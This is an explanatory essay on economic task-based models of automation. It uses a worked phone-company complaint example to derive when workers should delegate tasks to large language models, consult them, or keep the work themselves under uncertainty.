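# Task-based models of automation under uncertainty, and what they predict about which tasks workers hand to large language models

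## Tasks, automation and three kinds of uncertainty

Task-based models of automation are economic models of how firms divide work between people and machines. They describe production as a set of tasks, which are units of work that each produce an output and that a firm can assign to a person, a machine or both. Economists first used the models to study factory equipment and office computers. They now also apply them to large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and carry out written instructions. In the standard version, firms and workers know how to do every task and how much of it a machine can do in an hour. In newer models that drop this assumption, the decision to hand a task to a machine depends on what information the worker and the machine each lack.

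In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) illustrate the task view with a smartphone. Producing one involves designing it, making the chip and the camera, assembling the parts, checking the quality and getting the phone into shops. Assembly alone could be done by craft workers, low-skill workers, people working alongside computerized equipment, or robots. Older models could not represent that choice, because they put all labor and all capital into one equation for the whole economy and treated new technology as making a type of worker more productive at everything. In the task view, a technology can raise productivity in a specific task, as a better drill does only for drilling.

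One office task illustrates the logic. A customer writes to her phone company that it kept billing her after she cancelled, cites a consumer-protection law and threatens to sue. An employee in the complaints department has to draft a reply, but a machine could do it instead.

### The cost rule

Under the standard rule, the firm gives each task to whichever worker or machine produces a unit of it most cheaply. Write w for the hourly wage and h for the number of units the worker finishes in an hour. Write r for the hourly cost of the machine and m for the units it finishes in an hour. The firm uses the machine when

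r/m < w/h

or, rearranged, when m/h > r/w. The second form compares the machine's speed relative to the worker's with its price relative to the worker's. If no machine can yet do the task, m is zero and the worker keeps it at any wage. Acemoglu and Restrepo's models treat automation as a jump in m from zero to some positive number, in a task that people used to do.

Suppose the complaints employee earns $30 an hour and has two tasks. The employee can log 20 complaints an hour in the database, at $1.50 each, or write two replies an hour, at $15 each. The firm also has an old template-based software package that costs $12 an hour to run. It logs 60 complaints an hour, at 20 cents each, but takes two hours of adjustment to produce one acceptable reply, at a cost of $24. So the software does the logging and the employee writes the replies.

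If the wage rises to $50, a reply by the employee costs $25, and the firm switches to the software, even though the software writes replies at a quarter of the employee's speed. The choice depends on comparative advantage, which means being better at one task relative to another, or relative to cost, rather than simply being better. If an LLM also costs $12 an hour and writes 40 replies in that time, each reply costs 30 cents, and the employee would keep the task only at a wage below 60 cents an hour.

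In the model, a task's total output is what workers produce plus what machines produce, so each unit comes from one or the other. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this as a simplification that suits robots and computer-controlled machine tools, which need little human involvement. They add that nothing important changes if workers use some tools or machines need some operators, as long as the tools and operators account for a small share of the work. The human share is not small when an employee reads an LLM's draft and rewrites half of it.

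### Routine tasks, and why the word lost its force

The modern line of models starts with *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (Zeira, 1998), which studies inventions that save labor but require more capital. Only highly productive countries adopt them. The same mechanism operates in the example of the office, where the machine is available at both wages but is worth buying only when the wage rises from $30 to $50.

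That leaves open which tasks a machine can do at all. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, proposed an answer that shaped the next two decades of research. They argued that a modern computer works on the same principle as the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions punched into cards. Both need someone to specify every step. They therefore called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, and predicted that computers would take over routine tasks and assist people with the rest.

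The limit on routine work came from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. Most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled check, but in 2003 nobody could write down the rules well enough for a programmer to use them. Autor and colleagues therefore classified record-keeping, calculation and repetitive customer service as routine, and medical diagnosis, selling and legal writing as nonroutine. By that classification, the phone company's software should log the complaint but not write the reply, as it did in the example at the $30 wage.

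Their evidence was good for its time. They matched government descriptions of job requirements to US workforce data from 1960 to 1998 and ranked jobs on a scale whose average was 50 in 1960. By 1998 the average for routine cognitive tasks had fallen to 44, while the averages for nonroutine analytic and nonroutine interactive tasks had risen to 59 and 62. The shifts were concentrated in the industries that computerized fastest, and they were small in the 1960s, before computers had spread. This timing is the most persuasive part of the evidence, because a slow rise in schooling would not by itself produce it. The shifts also appeared among workers at every level of education.

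Later work kept the cost rule and extended the model. Acemoglu and Autor (2011) ordered tasks by complexity, with low-, middle- and high-skilled workers each having a comparative advantage in part of the range. They also distinguished technology that makes workers more productive from technology that replaces them. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, added the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage.

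Whether a task was routine predicted whether it would be automated, because a programmer had to write the rules. Autor and colleagues described this as a limit of the technology at the time. In a footnote, they mentioned pattern-recognition software, such as neural networks, and said it had so far played little part in the computer revolution. LLMs descend from that software. They learn from examples and pick up regularities that no one has written down. In the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) uses Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge to distinguish AI from traditional computing. An LLM can do a task well even when no one knows the rules for it, and legal writing is an obvious candidate.

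Economists have proposed replacements for the old dividing line. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, distinguishes easy-to-learn tasks from hard-to-learn ones, where the right decision depends heavily on context and there is no objective measure of the outcome. An MIT Sloan account of the paper gives diagnosing a persistent cough as an example of a hard task. Diagnosis was also on the 2003 list, because nobody could write the rules for it at the time. Now it counts as hard because the link between the doctor's action and the patient's recovery is difficult to trace. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, go further and draw the line between measurable and non-measurable work, regardless of the job's prestige.

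Neither dividing line is as clear as the old one between routine and nonroutine tasks, which a programmer could test by trying to write the program. But both proposals shift the question from whether anyone can state the method to whether anyone can recognize a good result, which is not a factor in the standard cost rule.

### Exposure, adoption, delegation and consultation

Without a simple test like "routine", researchers turned to rating tasks one by one. They usually take the tasks from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations and their tasks. The 2023 version lists 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. The entries are short and fairly general. For example, one task for online merchants is to send customers e-mail confirmation of a purchase, and one for gambling cage workers is to cash checks for patrons.

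Eloundou, Manning and colleagues produced the ratings that most later work reacts to in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They defined a task as directly exposed if access to an LLM could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality, and as indirectly exposed if that would require extra software built on top of the LLM. Exposure is a rating of whether an LLM could do or speed up a task, whether or not anyone uses it. Human raters judged about 15% of tasks directly exposed and 47% exposed either directly or indirectly. The combined figure was 56% when GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, did the rating.

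These numbers are now mostly of historical interest, since the raters had the models of early 2023 in mind, but a weakness in the method still matters. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of the labels for direct exposure, but two raters who each tagged about 15% of tasks at random would agree on roughly 75%. The correlation between the two sets of labels was 0.22, compared with 0.65 for the broader measure that includes extra software. The two sets also matched well once Eloundou and colleagues averaged them over occupations. So the ratings are a better guide to which occupations LLMs might affect than to what will happen to any single task.

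Newer ratings aim to reflect the actual work more closely. The prompt in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) instructs the rater to imagine being a worker of average expertise with ordinary office tools. The study passed tasks on to real workers if the estimated time savings were above 10%, a much lower threshold than half. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which a language model plays the worker, splits the task into steps and estimates the time saved on each. It also shows a rubric that separates full automation from cases where the system can do 80–100% of the task well but a person must still oversee it, for reasons such as legal liability or rare catastrophic failures.

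That last distinction concerns how people use the machine, which exposure alone does not measure. Adoption means actual use of the machine for a task, and even a highly exposed task may have none. It takes two forms. In delegation, the machine does the task and the worker does not redo it, as when the complaints employee pastes in the customer's letter and sends what comes back. In consultation, the worker keeps the task and uses the machine's answer as an input. The employee might ask the LLM what the cited law requires, then write the reply unaided.

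Delegation and consultation are harder to tell apart in practice than by definition. In 2023, Noy and Zhang ran an experiment, shown in Autor's slides, with 453 college-educated professionals doing writing tasks typical of their occupations. Those with access to ChatGPT took 17 minutes on average instead of 27 and earned higher grades. A third of them said they had submitted ChatGPT's first output unedited, which is delegation. Another 53% said they had edited it, which resembles consultation, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text, most of them for two minutes or less, and their changes were mostly superficial. Participants with ChatGPT got no better grades than unedited ChatGPT text did.

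Judging by their behavior, most of the self-described editors had also delegated. Participants risked little by skipping the checking, because evaluators graded the texts and no client acted on them. The result therefore doesn't show how people treat a real legal complaint.

### What the cost rule takes as known

The earlier example implicitly assumed that the LLM's 30-cent reply was acceptable. Suppose instead that one LLM reply in 20 is bad, compared with one in 100 of the employee's, and that a bad reply costs the firm $400 in refunds and legal fees. The expected cost of an LLM reply is then 30 cents plus $20, or $20.30. The employee's reply costs $15 plus $4, or $19, so keeping the employee on the task is slightly cheaper. If a bad reply costs only $100, the expected cost is $5.30 for the LLM and $16 for the employee, so using the LLM is much cheaper.

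An economist could add these losses to the unit cost and keep the rule unchanged, provided the firm knows the two error rates and they apply to the letter at hand. In many offices, neither condition holds. Exposure ratings also leave out this uncertainty. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure at "equivalent quality", meaning that the recipient would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. The rater therefore assumes the output is good enough, which the worker still has to judge.

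What the firm and the worker may not know comes in three kinds, and they call for different models.

The first uncertainty is about which method is best. The company could apologize and refund the customer, offer a credit without admitting fault, contest the claim, or pass it to its lawyers. The best choice depends on what a salesperson promised her on the phone, how the company settled similar complaints last year, and how a court would read the law she cites. Economists call the best method for a particular case the target, and the worker and the LLM both have to guess it. The employee may remember last year's settlements, while the LLM was trained on many legal letters but has no record of this customer unless someone supplies it. Formal models of this uncertainty measure how far each guess is likely to be from the target.

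A task's difficulty is a separate source of uncertainty. Two complaints can look alike, but one needs a ten-minute standard letter while the other depends on a clause in an old contract and needs a specialist. A firm often learns which it has only after someone has started work. Difficulty can be uncertain even when the method is clear. Anyone in the department knows how to find the contract a customer signed, but finding it might take a minute or an afternoon.

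The third unknown is how reliable the LLM is on this particular letter. It returns a fluent draft that quotes a section of the law, and the employee does not know whether the draft represents that section accurately. Even an employee who knows exactly what a good reply would contain may be unable to tell, without checking, whether this one contains it. Checking a legal question may take nearly as much time as writing the reply from scratch. Catalini and colleagues base their whole account on this problem, comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. They argue that the first widely used AI products clustered in chat, images and short pieces of code because people can judge those in seconds. When a task is cheap to automate but expensive to verify, they expect firms to deploy the machine anyway and let the errors accumulate. The complaints department would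 have a strong incentive to do this if customers rarely sued.

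## When the best way to do a task is unknown

Suppose the phone company decides to offer the customer money to drop her complaint. She will sue if the offer is too low, and the company will pay more than it had to if the offer is too high. Neither the employee nor the LLM knows exactly what the best offer is. The cost rule cannot capture this problem, because it assumes that the employee and the LLM would produce the same reply.

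In the 1990s, economists studying how people get better at their jobs modeled a worker's guesses about the best way to do a task. In *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1995), a worker repeatedly tries to hit a target and learns from each attempt where it tends to lie. No published study appears to derive a rule for handing tasks to a machine from this model and then compare that rule with how people use LLMs. But the rule can be derived in a few lines of algebra, and several recent models of AI contain parts of it.

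### The target and the guess

Write θ for the target and a for the method the worker or machine actually chooses. Output is

A[1 − (a − θ)²]

where A, the stakes, is the value of the task done perfectly. In the complaint example, let A be $100 and measure offers in hundreds of dollars. If the best offer is $180 and the employee offers $150, the miss is 0.3. Its square is 0.09, so the reply is worth $91. A miss of $10 would cost the company only $1, while a miss of $100 would wipe out the whole value.

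Squaring the error gives small errors little weight and large ones a lot, which is reasonable near the best offer. Paying the customer $10 too much costs $10, but it also makes a lawsuit slightly less likely. These two effects almost cancel near the best offer, but not further from it.

The employee has to choose a before learning θ. Suppose the employee's beliefs about θ have mean μ and variance v. The expected squared miss is then

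v + (a − μ)²

The employee cannot change v at this point but can make the other term zero by choosing a = μ. So the best guess is the mean of the employee's beliefs, and expected output is A(1 − v). The variance v is the remaining uncertainty, and its square root gives the size of a typical miss. If v = 0.16, the employee is typically off by about $40, and the reply is worth $84 on average.

### When to delegate

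From here on, w and c are the costs of having the worker or the machine do the whole task once, rather than hourly rates. Write v_H for the worker's remaining uncertainty and v_M for the machine's. The worker produces an expected A(1 − v_H) − w after costs, and the machine produces A(1 − v_M) − c. Delegation is better when

w − c > A(v_M − v_H)

The left side is the money saved by using the machine, and the right side is the value lost because the machine's guess is worse. If the worker and the machine have equally good information, the right side is zero and the firm returns to the cost rule. If the machine has better information, the right side is negative, and the firm should delegate even if the machine costs slightly more than the worker.

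Dividing by A gives the same rule as a limit on the machine's uncertainty:

v_M < v_H + (w − c)/A

If a worker costs $20, a machine costs $1 and the stakes are $100, the machine gets the task as long as its variance exceeds the worker's by no more than 0.19. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a user similarly delegates a task when the AI's error on it is below some tolerance. That tolerance is a given number, whereas in the target model it depends on the wage, the machine's price, the stakes and how much the worker knows.

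The variances v_M and v_H affect delegation only through the difference between them. Suppose neither the employee nor the LLM can know whether the customer has a brother who is a lawyer, and this adds 0.2 to both variances. Each reply is now worth $20 less, but the better choice is the same as before. A task will therefore not necessarily stay with people because its outcome is hard to predict. For example, nobody in a marketing department can predict which subject line will get customers to open an e-mail. If the LLM's guess is about as bad as the marketer's, the firm should use whichever guess costs less.

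The level of the variances does affect whether the task is worth doing at all. If both are 0.85, a perfectly rational firm would not pay an employee $20 for a reply with an expected value of $15, but it might pay $1 for one from an LLM.

*Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* (2023) instead ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that skilled workers have an advantage in the complex ones. It measures complexity with entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For a normal distribution, entropy rises with the variance, so this ranking depends on how uncertain a task is overall. The target model would give the same result only if the machine's uncertainty rises faster than the worker's as tasks get more complex, which may often be true but is a separate assumption.

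Higher stakes favor whoever is better informed. If the worker knows more, delegating to the LLM makes sense only when the stakes, A, are below (w − c)/(v_M − v_H). With v_H at 0.16 and v_M at 0.36, the limit is $95, so the LLM should write the reply when $90 is at stake, but the employee should write it when $100 is. If the LLM knows more and is also cheaper, it should get the task at any stakes, and its advantage grows with A. Contrary to common intuition, important work in this model stays with people only when they have a better idea of what to do.

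*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) arrives at nearly the same rule without the cost terms. In its model, a person and a machine observe different features of a case. Each does best by choosing the average of the best actions given those features, and the person delegates when the machine's expected loss is lower. The paper also accounts for what can be inferred from the person's choice to delegate a case, which the simple rule does not. If the employee sends the LLM only letters from customers to whom nobody made special promises, a designer who anticipates this can have the machine assume that there were no promises, which improves its guesses on the letters it receives. The v_M in the rule should therefore be the machine's uncertainty on the tasks it would actually get, which may be quite different from its uncertainty on all complaints.

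Some models of automation deal with other kinds of uncertainty. In *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information*, Valenzuela-Stookey (2025) assumes that the firm knows how well workers and machines perform every task, but not which tasks its workers dislike. If that ignorance is severe, automating one task can make it more expensive to get the others done. This is a problem of managing people, and it would remain even if everyone knew the best way to do every task.

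### Adding consultation

So far either the employee or the LLM writes the reply alone. But they lack different information, so the employee may do better by asking the LLM for help.

Suppose the best offer is the sum of two parts. One is public and depends on how courts treat the law the customer cites. The other is context, such as the salesperson's promises and the company's past settlements. The employee knows the context but is unsure about the public part, with variance p, so v_H = p. The LLM knows the public part but is unsure about the context, with variance s, so v_M = s. If the employee asks the LLM about the law and then adjusts the offer for the context, no uncertainty remains.

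Consultation costs more than either alternative because the company pays for both the employee and the LLM, plus the extra time the employee needs to ask the question and read the answer. If that time costs $5, and A = 100, w = 20 and c = 1 as before, consultation nets 100 − 20 − 1 − 5 = $74, whatever p and s are. These numbers are made up for illustration.

| Remaining uncertainty | Worker alone | Delegation | Consultation |
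|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.16, s = 0.09 | $64 | **$90** | $74 |
| p = 0.16, s = 0.36 | $64 | $63 | **$74** |
| p = 0.01, s = 0.36 | **$79** | $63 | $74 |

In the top row, the LLM would typically miss by only $30 without the context, too little to justify paying the employee to correct it. In the middle row, the context matters more. The LLM would be off by about $60 without it, so the company wants to involve the employee, who still needs help with the law. In the bottom row, the employee knows the law well enough to be within about $10, and an LLM's answer adds too little to justify the time.

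Consultation beats working alone when Ap is more than the cost of the machine and the extra time, which here means p above 0.06. It beats delegation when As is more than the cost of the worker and the extra time, which here means s above 0.25. Both conditions are easier to meet when the stakes are high. In the top row, only delegation is worth doing at $10, and it nets $8.10. Delegation still wins at $100, but consultation overtakes it once the stakes pass about $278. At $1,000, delegation nets $909 and consultation $974. The model predicts that the same employee will let an LLM handle trivial complaints entirely and ask it for advice on serious ones.

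When consultation is possible, the overall level of uncertainty can also affect which option is best. If p and s in the top row both rise by 0.3, the gap between them stays the same, and delegation still beats working alone, by $60 to $34. But consultation still nets $74, which now makes it the best choice. The uncertainty about the customer's brother was different because neither side could find out about him. Here, each side can provide information the other lacks, so consultation becomes more valuable as the amount of missing information grows.

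All this holds only if the employee can separate the LLM's information about the law from its guesses about the context. If the LLM only recommends offering $140, the employee has to work out which guess about the salesperson's promises led to that figure before correcting for it. Asking only about the law avoids this problem, which is one reason to ask for a piece of information rather than a finished letter.

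The example also assumes that the LLM is always right about the law. If its answer has an error variance of 0.04 (a typical miss of $20), the employee should combine it with their own estimate, giving more weight to the one with the lower variance. With p at 0.16 and independent errors, the best weights are 0.8 for the LLM's answer and 0.2 for the employee's estimate. That leaves an uncertainty of 0.032, and consulting the LLM nets $70.80, still more than the $64 from working alone.

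Jovanovic and Rousseau (2025) describe AI in a similar way in *AI and Task Efficiency*. In each of their models, a person solves a problem using imperfect signals, and AI makes the signals more accurate. One model is about choosing among projects, another is about learning which tasks are harder so that people can do them in a better order, and a third is about learning on the job through a series of related problems. Jovanovic and Rousseau expect people to keep the role of interpreting the AI's output, because people have experience and other information that was not part of the problem they gave it. The employee who adjusts the LLM's legal answer to account for a salesperson's promise is using this kind of information.

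They also find that AI can favor either abler or less able people, depending on how it helps them. In the complaint example, less informed employees gain more. Before subtracting the $6 cost of consulting it, the LLM's imperfect answer is worth $32.40 to an employee with p at 0.36, $12.80 to one with p at 0.16, and 20 cents to one with p at 0.01. These figures assume that every employee handles complaints with the same amount of money at stake. If the company gives its best-informed employees the complaints with the most money at stake, those employees could gain more in dollars despite learning less.

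Consultation also fits poorly into the older task models, where either a worker or a machine produces each unit. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) address this in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, where AI tools improve workers' output but workers still do the tasks. They mainly study the whole economy, and find that productivity depends heavily on tasks with too few workers, which slow down all the others. The target model is narrower, but it gives a reason why a worker would want the tool for one task and not another.

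### Practice, data and the reluctant expert

The delegation rule takes v_H as given, and Jovanovic and Nyarko's model explains where it comes from. In it, the target varies from one case to the next around an average that the worker does not know. In surgery, for example, the best way to operate on a particular patient differs somewhat from the best way on average. The surgeon learns a little more about the average from each case.

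Write x₀ for the worker's initial variance about the average target, and σ² for the variance from case to case. After n cases, the variance about the average is

x_n = σ²x₀ / (σ² + n·x₀)

and expected output is A(1 − x_n − σ²). Practice shrinks x_n toward zero but does nothing about σ². Take x₀ = 0.3, σ² = 0.1 and A = 100. A beginner produces $60 on average. After one case the figure is $82.50, after three it is $87 and after nine it is $88.90. It never exceeds $90. Most of the learning happens right at the start.

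Workers in many real jobs learn more slowly than the model with one target predicts. Jovanovic and Nyarko found that surgeons were still improving after hundreds of operations, and concluded that the model needed more than one target. In their extended model, an activity requires N decisions, each with its own target, and output is the product of how well each decision goes. They fitted this model to 12 learning processes. Those with the largest total gains tended to take longer to learn, involve more decisions and produce bigger differences between learners. Because they inferred the number of decisions from the learning curves, these results support the general form of the model more than any particular value of N.

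A small disadvantage on each decision can rule out delegating a long task, because mistakes compound. Suppose the worker's uncertainty on each decision is 0.02 and the machine's is 0.05. On a task with one decision and stakes of $100, the machine produces $3 less than the worker but saves $19 in costs, so the firm should delegate. If the same task instead requires ten independent decisions that all have to go well, the worker produces about $82 and the machine about $60. The $22 difference is more than the $19 saved, so the worker should keep the task.

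Delegation could also affect how much the worker learns. In the model, people learn by seeing where the target turned out to be, and they see this whichever method they chose. An employee who delegates every letter would therefore learn as much as one who writes them all, provided she follows how each complaint ends. If she never looked at the outcomes, she would learn nothing, v_H would stay high, and delegation would be attractive again the next time. The assumption that people learn only from outcomes understates what they lose by delegating. Jovanovic and Nyarko acknowledge that practice can also help in ways that have little to do with information, as when a laborer becomes fitter and stronger by working.

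In *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996) apply the same idea to someone who can switch to a better technology. Switching means losing some expertise, and the bigger the technological leap, the bigger the loss. They show that someone can be so skilled with the old technology that they never switch again. Someone less skilled has less expertise to lose, so they may keep switching and can end up more productive.

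Suppose a familiar method is worth at most $100 and a new one at most $130. An expert has a variance of 0.05 with the familiar method and 0.30 with the new one, so switching would lower the expert's expected output on the next job from $95 to $91. A less experienced colleague with a variance of 0.25 on the familiar method would go from $75 to $91. If the colleague then practices until the variance falls to 0.05, the new method yields $123.50, compared with the expert's $95 on the familiar method. An expert who considers only the next job can therefore rationally refuse to switch. But an expert who cares about future jobs would accept losing $4 now to gain $28.50 later, so permanent refusal requires either impatience or a much larger initial drop.

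Under the delegation rule, experts have less reason to hand a task to an LLM because their v_H is lower, even if using the LLM takes no skill. The 1996 result adds a second reason. If it takes practice to learn what to ask an LLM and how to use the answer, experts may be slower to start because their current method already works well. This second reason is weaker for consultation than for an entirely new way of working, because experts who consult an LLM can still use what they know.

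The worker's uncertainty can also rise again. In *A Model of the Data Economy*, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) use a similar equation, in which the quality of a firm's product falls with the squared distance between its technique and the best one. But the best technique drifts over time, so old information gradually loses its value. If the drift adds 0.02 to the variance each month, an employee's variance will rise from 0.04 to 0.10 after three months without new information. In the phone company, the best technique might drift because customers learn what others have received and start asking for more.

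Farboodi and Veldkamp define a firm's stock of knowledge as the precision of its forecast, which is one divided by the variance. Firms add to it by producing, because every sale generates data. This creates a feedback loop, in which more data leads to better products, more sales and then more data. A firm with little data may even sell at a loss to get started. In the long run, however, diminishing returns outweigh this feedback. With A at $100, raising the precision from 2 to 4 adds $25 to expected output, but raising it from 4 to 8 adds only $12.50. More data cannot push the forecast error below zero or remove unpredictable randomness.

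Firms in this model do not choose between workers and machines, so it does not produce a delegation rule. It does, however, let firms buy and sell data, which learning by doing does not. Employees take their experience with them when they leave, but a record of past settlements can be copied and given to another person or a machine. Giving the record to a machine would lower v_M and could change who gets the task, even if the LLM itself did not improve.

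### How much depends on the assumptions

These models rely on the squared loss to make the variance enough to decide between worker and machine. The squared loss is a special case of the general problem in *A Theory of Decision-Making and Artificial Intelligence*, where someone receives a signal, updates their beliefs and picks the action with the highest expected payoff, and the payoff can take any form. Farboodi and Veldkamp also allow quality to be any decreasing function of the squared miss. With other forms, worker and machine can still be compared, but the variance may no longer be enough to decide between them.

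The squared loss treats offering $30 too much as equally bad as offering $30 too little, which is wrong if low offers lead to lawsuits. Suppose every dollar below the target costs four times as much as every dollar above it. The best offer is then the one that the employee thinks has an 80% chance of being at or above the target. If the employee's beliefs follow a normal distribution and the typical miss is $40, this means offering about $34 more than the mean. An LLM with a typical miss of $30 would need to add only about $25. The better-informed side still has the advantage, so this change affects the size of the offer more than the choice of who should write the letter.

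A more serious problem arises when a reply is either good enough or useless, because variance then doesn't determine how often the reply is good enough. For example, an employee who is always off by $30, in one direction or the other, has the same variance (0.09) as an LLM that is exactly right 91% of the time and off by $100 in the other 9%, so the target model rates them equally. If any offer within $50 of the target settles the complaint, the employee always succeeds and the LLM fails 9% of the time. But if the offer has to be within $20, the employee always fails and the LLM still succeeds 91% of the time.

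*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) avoids this problem by giving the worker and the AI each a probability of success. If the worker does not check the output and a failure is worth nothing, the worker delegates when w − c is greater than A times the difference between the worker's success rate and the AI's. This rule has the same form as the earlier one, with failure rates in place of variances. The success-rate model is better for tasks with a clear pass or fail, such as filing a form correctly, while the target model is better when being close is worth something. The target model also explains how two incomplete sets of information can combine into a good answer.

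Jovanovic and Nyarko also assume that the decision maker is risk-neutral and so cares only about the average result. Relaxing this assumption usually strengthens the case for the better-informed side. If misses follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of output is about 1.4 times Av. With stakes of $100, the standard deviation is roughly $23 when the variance of the misses is 0.16 and $13 when it is 0.09, so the side with the better average result is also more predictable.

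But if the firm is risk-averse, the level of uncertainty matters as well as the gap between worker and machine. Suppose the firm subtracts a penalty for unpredictable results, equal to $100 times the square of the variance. If the worker's variance is 0.1 and the machine's is 0.2, delegating the task is worth $75 and keeping it with the worker is worth $69. If the variances are 0.5 and 0.6, the gap is the same, but delegating is worth $3 and keeping the task is worth $5. A cautious firm might therefore keep a very uncertain task with a person even though the machine is only slightly less informed. A large company that sends thousands of letters has less reason to be cautious, because good and bad results average out. They average out less if the LLM makes the same mistake in every letter.

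The most doubtful assumption is that everyone knows the variances. Jovanovic and Nyarko's worker knows how much cases vary around the average target, though not the average itself, but an employee using an LLM may have only a vague idea of v_M. This matters less for delegation than one might expect, because expected output falls in proportion to the variance. If the employee thinks v_M is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25, a risk-neutral firm can use the average of 0.15.

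Consultation can go wrong more easily, because the employee has to decide how much to trust the answer. Suppose the employee gives the LLM's legal answer a weight of 0.8, believing that its error variance is 0.04. If the true figure is 0.64, the remaining uncertainty is 0.416, and the consultation nets $32.40, compared with $64 if the employee had ignored the LLM. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that the best policy can change substantially when the decision maker does not know how accurate the AI's signal is. One of its examples is a scientist who can easily ask a language model to predict the results of many experiments, but has to run the experiments to find out how accurate the predictions are.

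Some users may be deliberately cautious. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* notes that one bad failure can outweigh many small gains, and describes a rule that uses a high estimate of the AI's error rather than the average. Suppose the employee's own variance is 0.16, and the LLM's variance has an average estimate of 0.15 and a high estimate of 0.40. The high estimate exceeds the tolerance in the complaint example, which is 0.16 + 0.19 = 0.35, so the cautious employee keeps the task, even though the LLM costs $19 less and would, on average, make a slightly better offer.

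## What the worker knows and what the machine knows

The delegation rule depends on the remaining uncertainty of both the worker and the machine, and so far both have been made-up numbers. Practice lowers the worker's uncertainty, but ten years of handling billing complaints may be little help with a complaint about leaked data. Likewise, an LLM may have been trained on thousands of legal letters, none of them similar to the one on the worker's desk.

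In *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs*, Cunningham (2025) traces both the worker's and the LLM's uncertainty to how closely a new question resembles those each already has answers to. The worker and the LLM can each answer questions that the other cannot. Some other models instead rank knowledge from easy to hard, so anyone who can answer a hard question can also answer the easier ones.

### Known and unknown questions

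In the simple version, every task is a question with one right answer. The worker knows the answers to some questions, and the LLM can correctly answer those in its training data. The worker consults the LLM only on questions that the LLM can answer correctly and the worker cannot.

Suppose 100 different questions come up in the complaints department each month, and the LLM can answer 70% of the questions an employee can answer and 70% of those the employee can't. A veteran who knows 90 of the answers will ask the LLM roughly seven questions, and a beginner who knows 40 will ask roughly 42. If the questions are about the company's own billing software, whose manual was never made public, the LLM might be able to answer only 10% of them. The veteran will then ask roughly one question and the beginner roughly six.

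This version assumes that people know which questions the LLM can answer. That is plausible for a question about the capital of Switzerland, but much less so for one about an obscure point of consumer law. This version also makes an LLM look like a search engine, but Cunningham sees two differences. An LLM takes less effort to consult, because it answers directly instead of sending the user to a page to skim. It can also answer a question that nobody has answered before, if the answer follows from the answers to related questions. Representing that ability requires a fuller model.

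### Distance from past cases

In the fuller version, a question is a list of features, each recorded as 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent. Take three features of a complaint: the customer threatens to sue, she cites a law, and she has been with the company for years. The answer is how far the best offer lies above or below the company's usual one:

answer = q₁w₁ + q₂w₂ + q₃w₃

The q's are the features and the w's are their effects on the best offer, which nobody observes directly. Before seeing any cases, the worker and the LLM both believe that each effect has a mean of zero and a variance of σ², independently of the others. They learn by seeing past questions with their correct answers. Cunningham shows that the expected squared error on a new question is then

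σ² × (distance from the new question to the space spanned by past questions)²

The space spanned by past questions contains everything one can build by adding and subtracting multiples of them. If the new question lies in that space, combining the past answers in the same way gives the new answer exactly. The error comes from the part of the new question that lies outside the space.

In this example, σ² is 1. The new customer threatens to sue, cites a law and joined recently, so the question is (1, 1, −1). The employee has handled one complaint, (1, 1, 1), from a long-standing customer who also threatened to sue and cited a law. The closest point to the new question on the line through that case is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which leaves a gap of (2/3, 2/3, −4/3). The expected squared error is the sum of the squares of these numbers, 8/3. With no experience it would have been 3, so the one case has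 helped only a little.

The LLM has data on that case and one more, (1, −1, 1), from a long-standing customer who threatened to sue without citing a law. The closest point it can build is (0, 1, 0), half the difference between its two cases. That leaves a gap of (1, 0, −1) and an error of 2. Since the two cases differ only in whether the customer cited a law, comparing them isolates the effect of citing one. But both customers were long-standing and both threatened to sue, so the LLM cannot determine which of those two facts raised the offer.

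We can put these errors directly into the delegation rule. With offers in hundreds of dollars and σ² at 0.06, the employee's remaining uncertainty is 0.16, as in earlier examples, and the LLM's is 0.12. Because the LLM's uncertainty is lower, it should get the task at any stakes if it is also cheaper.

Averaged over all possible questions, the expected squared error is σ²(p − r), where p is the number of features and r is the number of past questions that cannot be built from the others. With σ² = 1, the average is 2 for the employee and 1 for the LLM. The LLM gets four of the eight possible kinds of letter exactly right, those where the threat and the long relationship are both present or both absent. On the other four, its expected squared error is 2. An employee who tried the LLM on only a few letters of the first kind would greatly overestimate its accuracy.

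In this formula, someone who has handled the same complaint a thousand times knows no more than someone who has handled it once, because Cunningham assumes that every past answer was exactly right. Repetition does help in Jovanovic and Nyarko's model, where the target varies from case to case. An employee in a real job needs repeated cases to learn what usually works, and also needs varied cases to learn why it works.

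### Two poor guesses and one good answer

Suppose the true effects are $60 for the threat, $20 for citing a law and $10 for a long relationship. The best offer to the new customer is $60 + $20 − $10 = $70 above the usual one.

A different employee has handled one complaint, from a recent customer who threatened to sue without citing a law. The best offer in that case was $30 above the usual one. The employee would guess $10 for the new customer from that case alone, and the LLM would guess $20 from its two cases. Averaging the guesses gives $15, which is still far too low.

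But the employee can do much better than average them. The LLM's $20 equals the effect of citing a law, because its guesses about the other two features cancel out. The employee's old case differs from the new one only in that feature, and changing a feature from −1 to 1 adds twice its effect. So the right offer is exactly $30 + 2 × $20 = $70.

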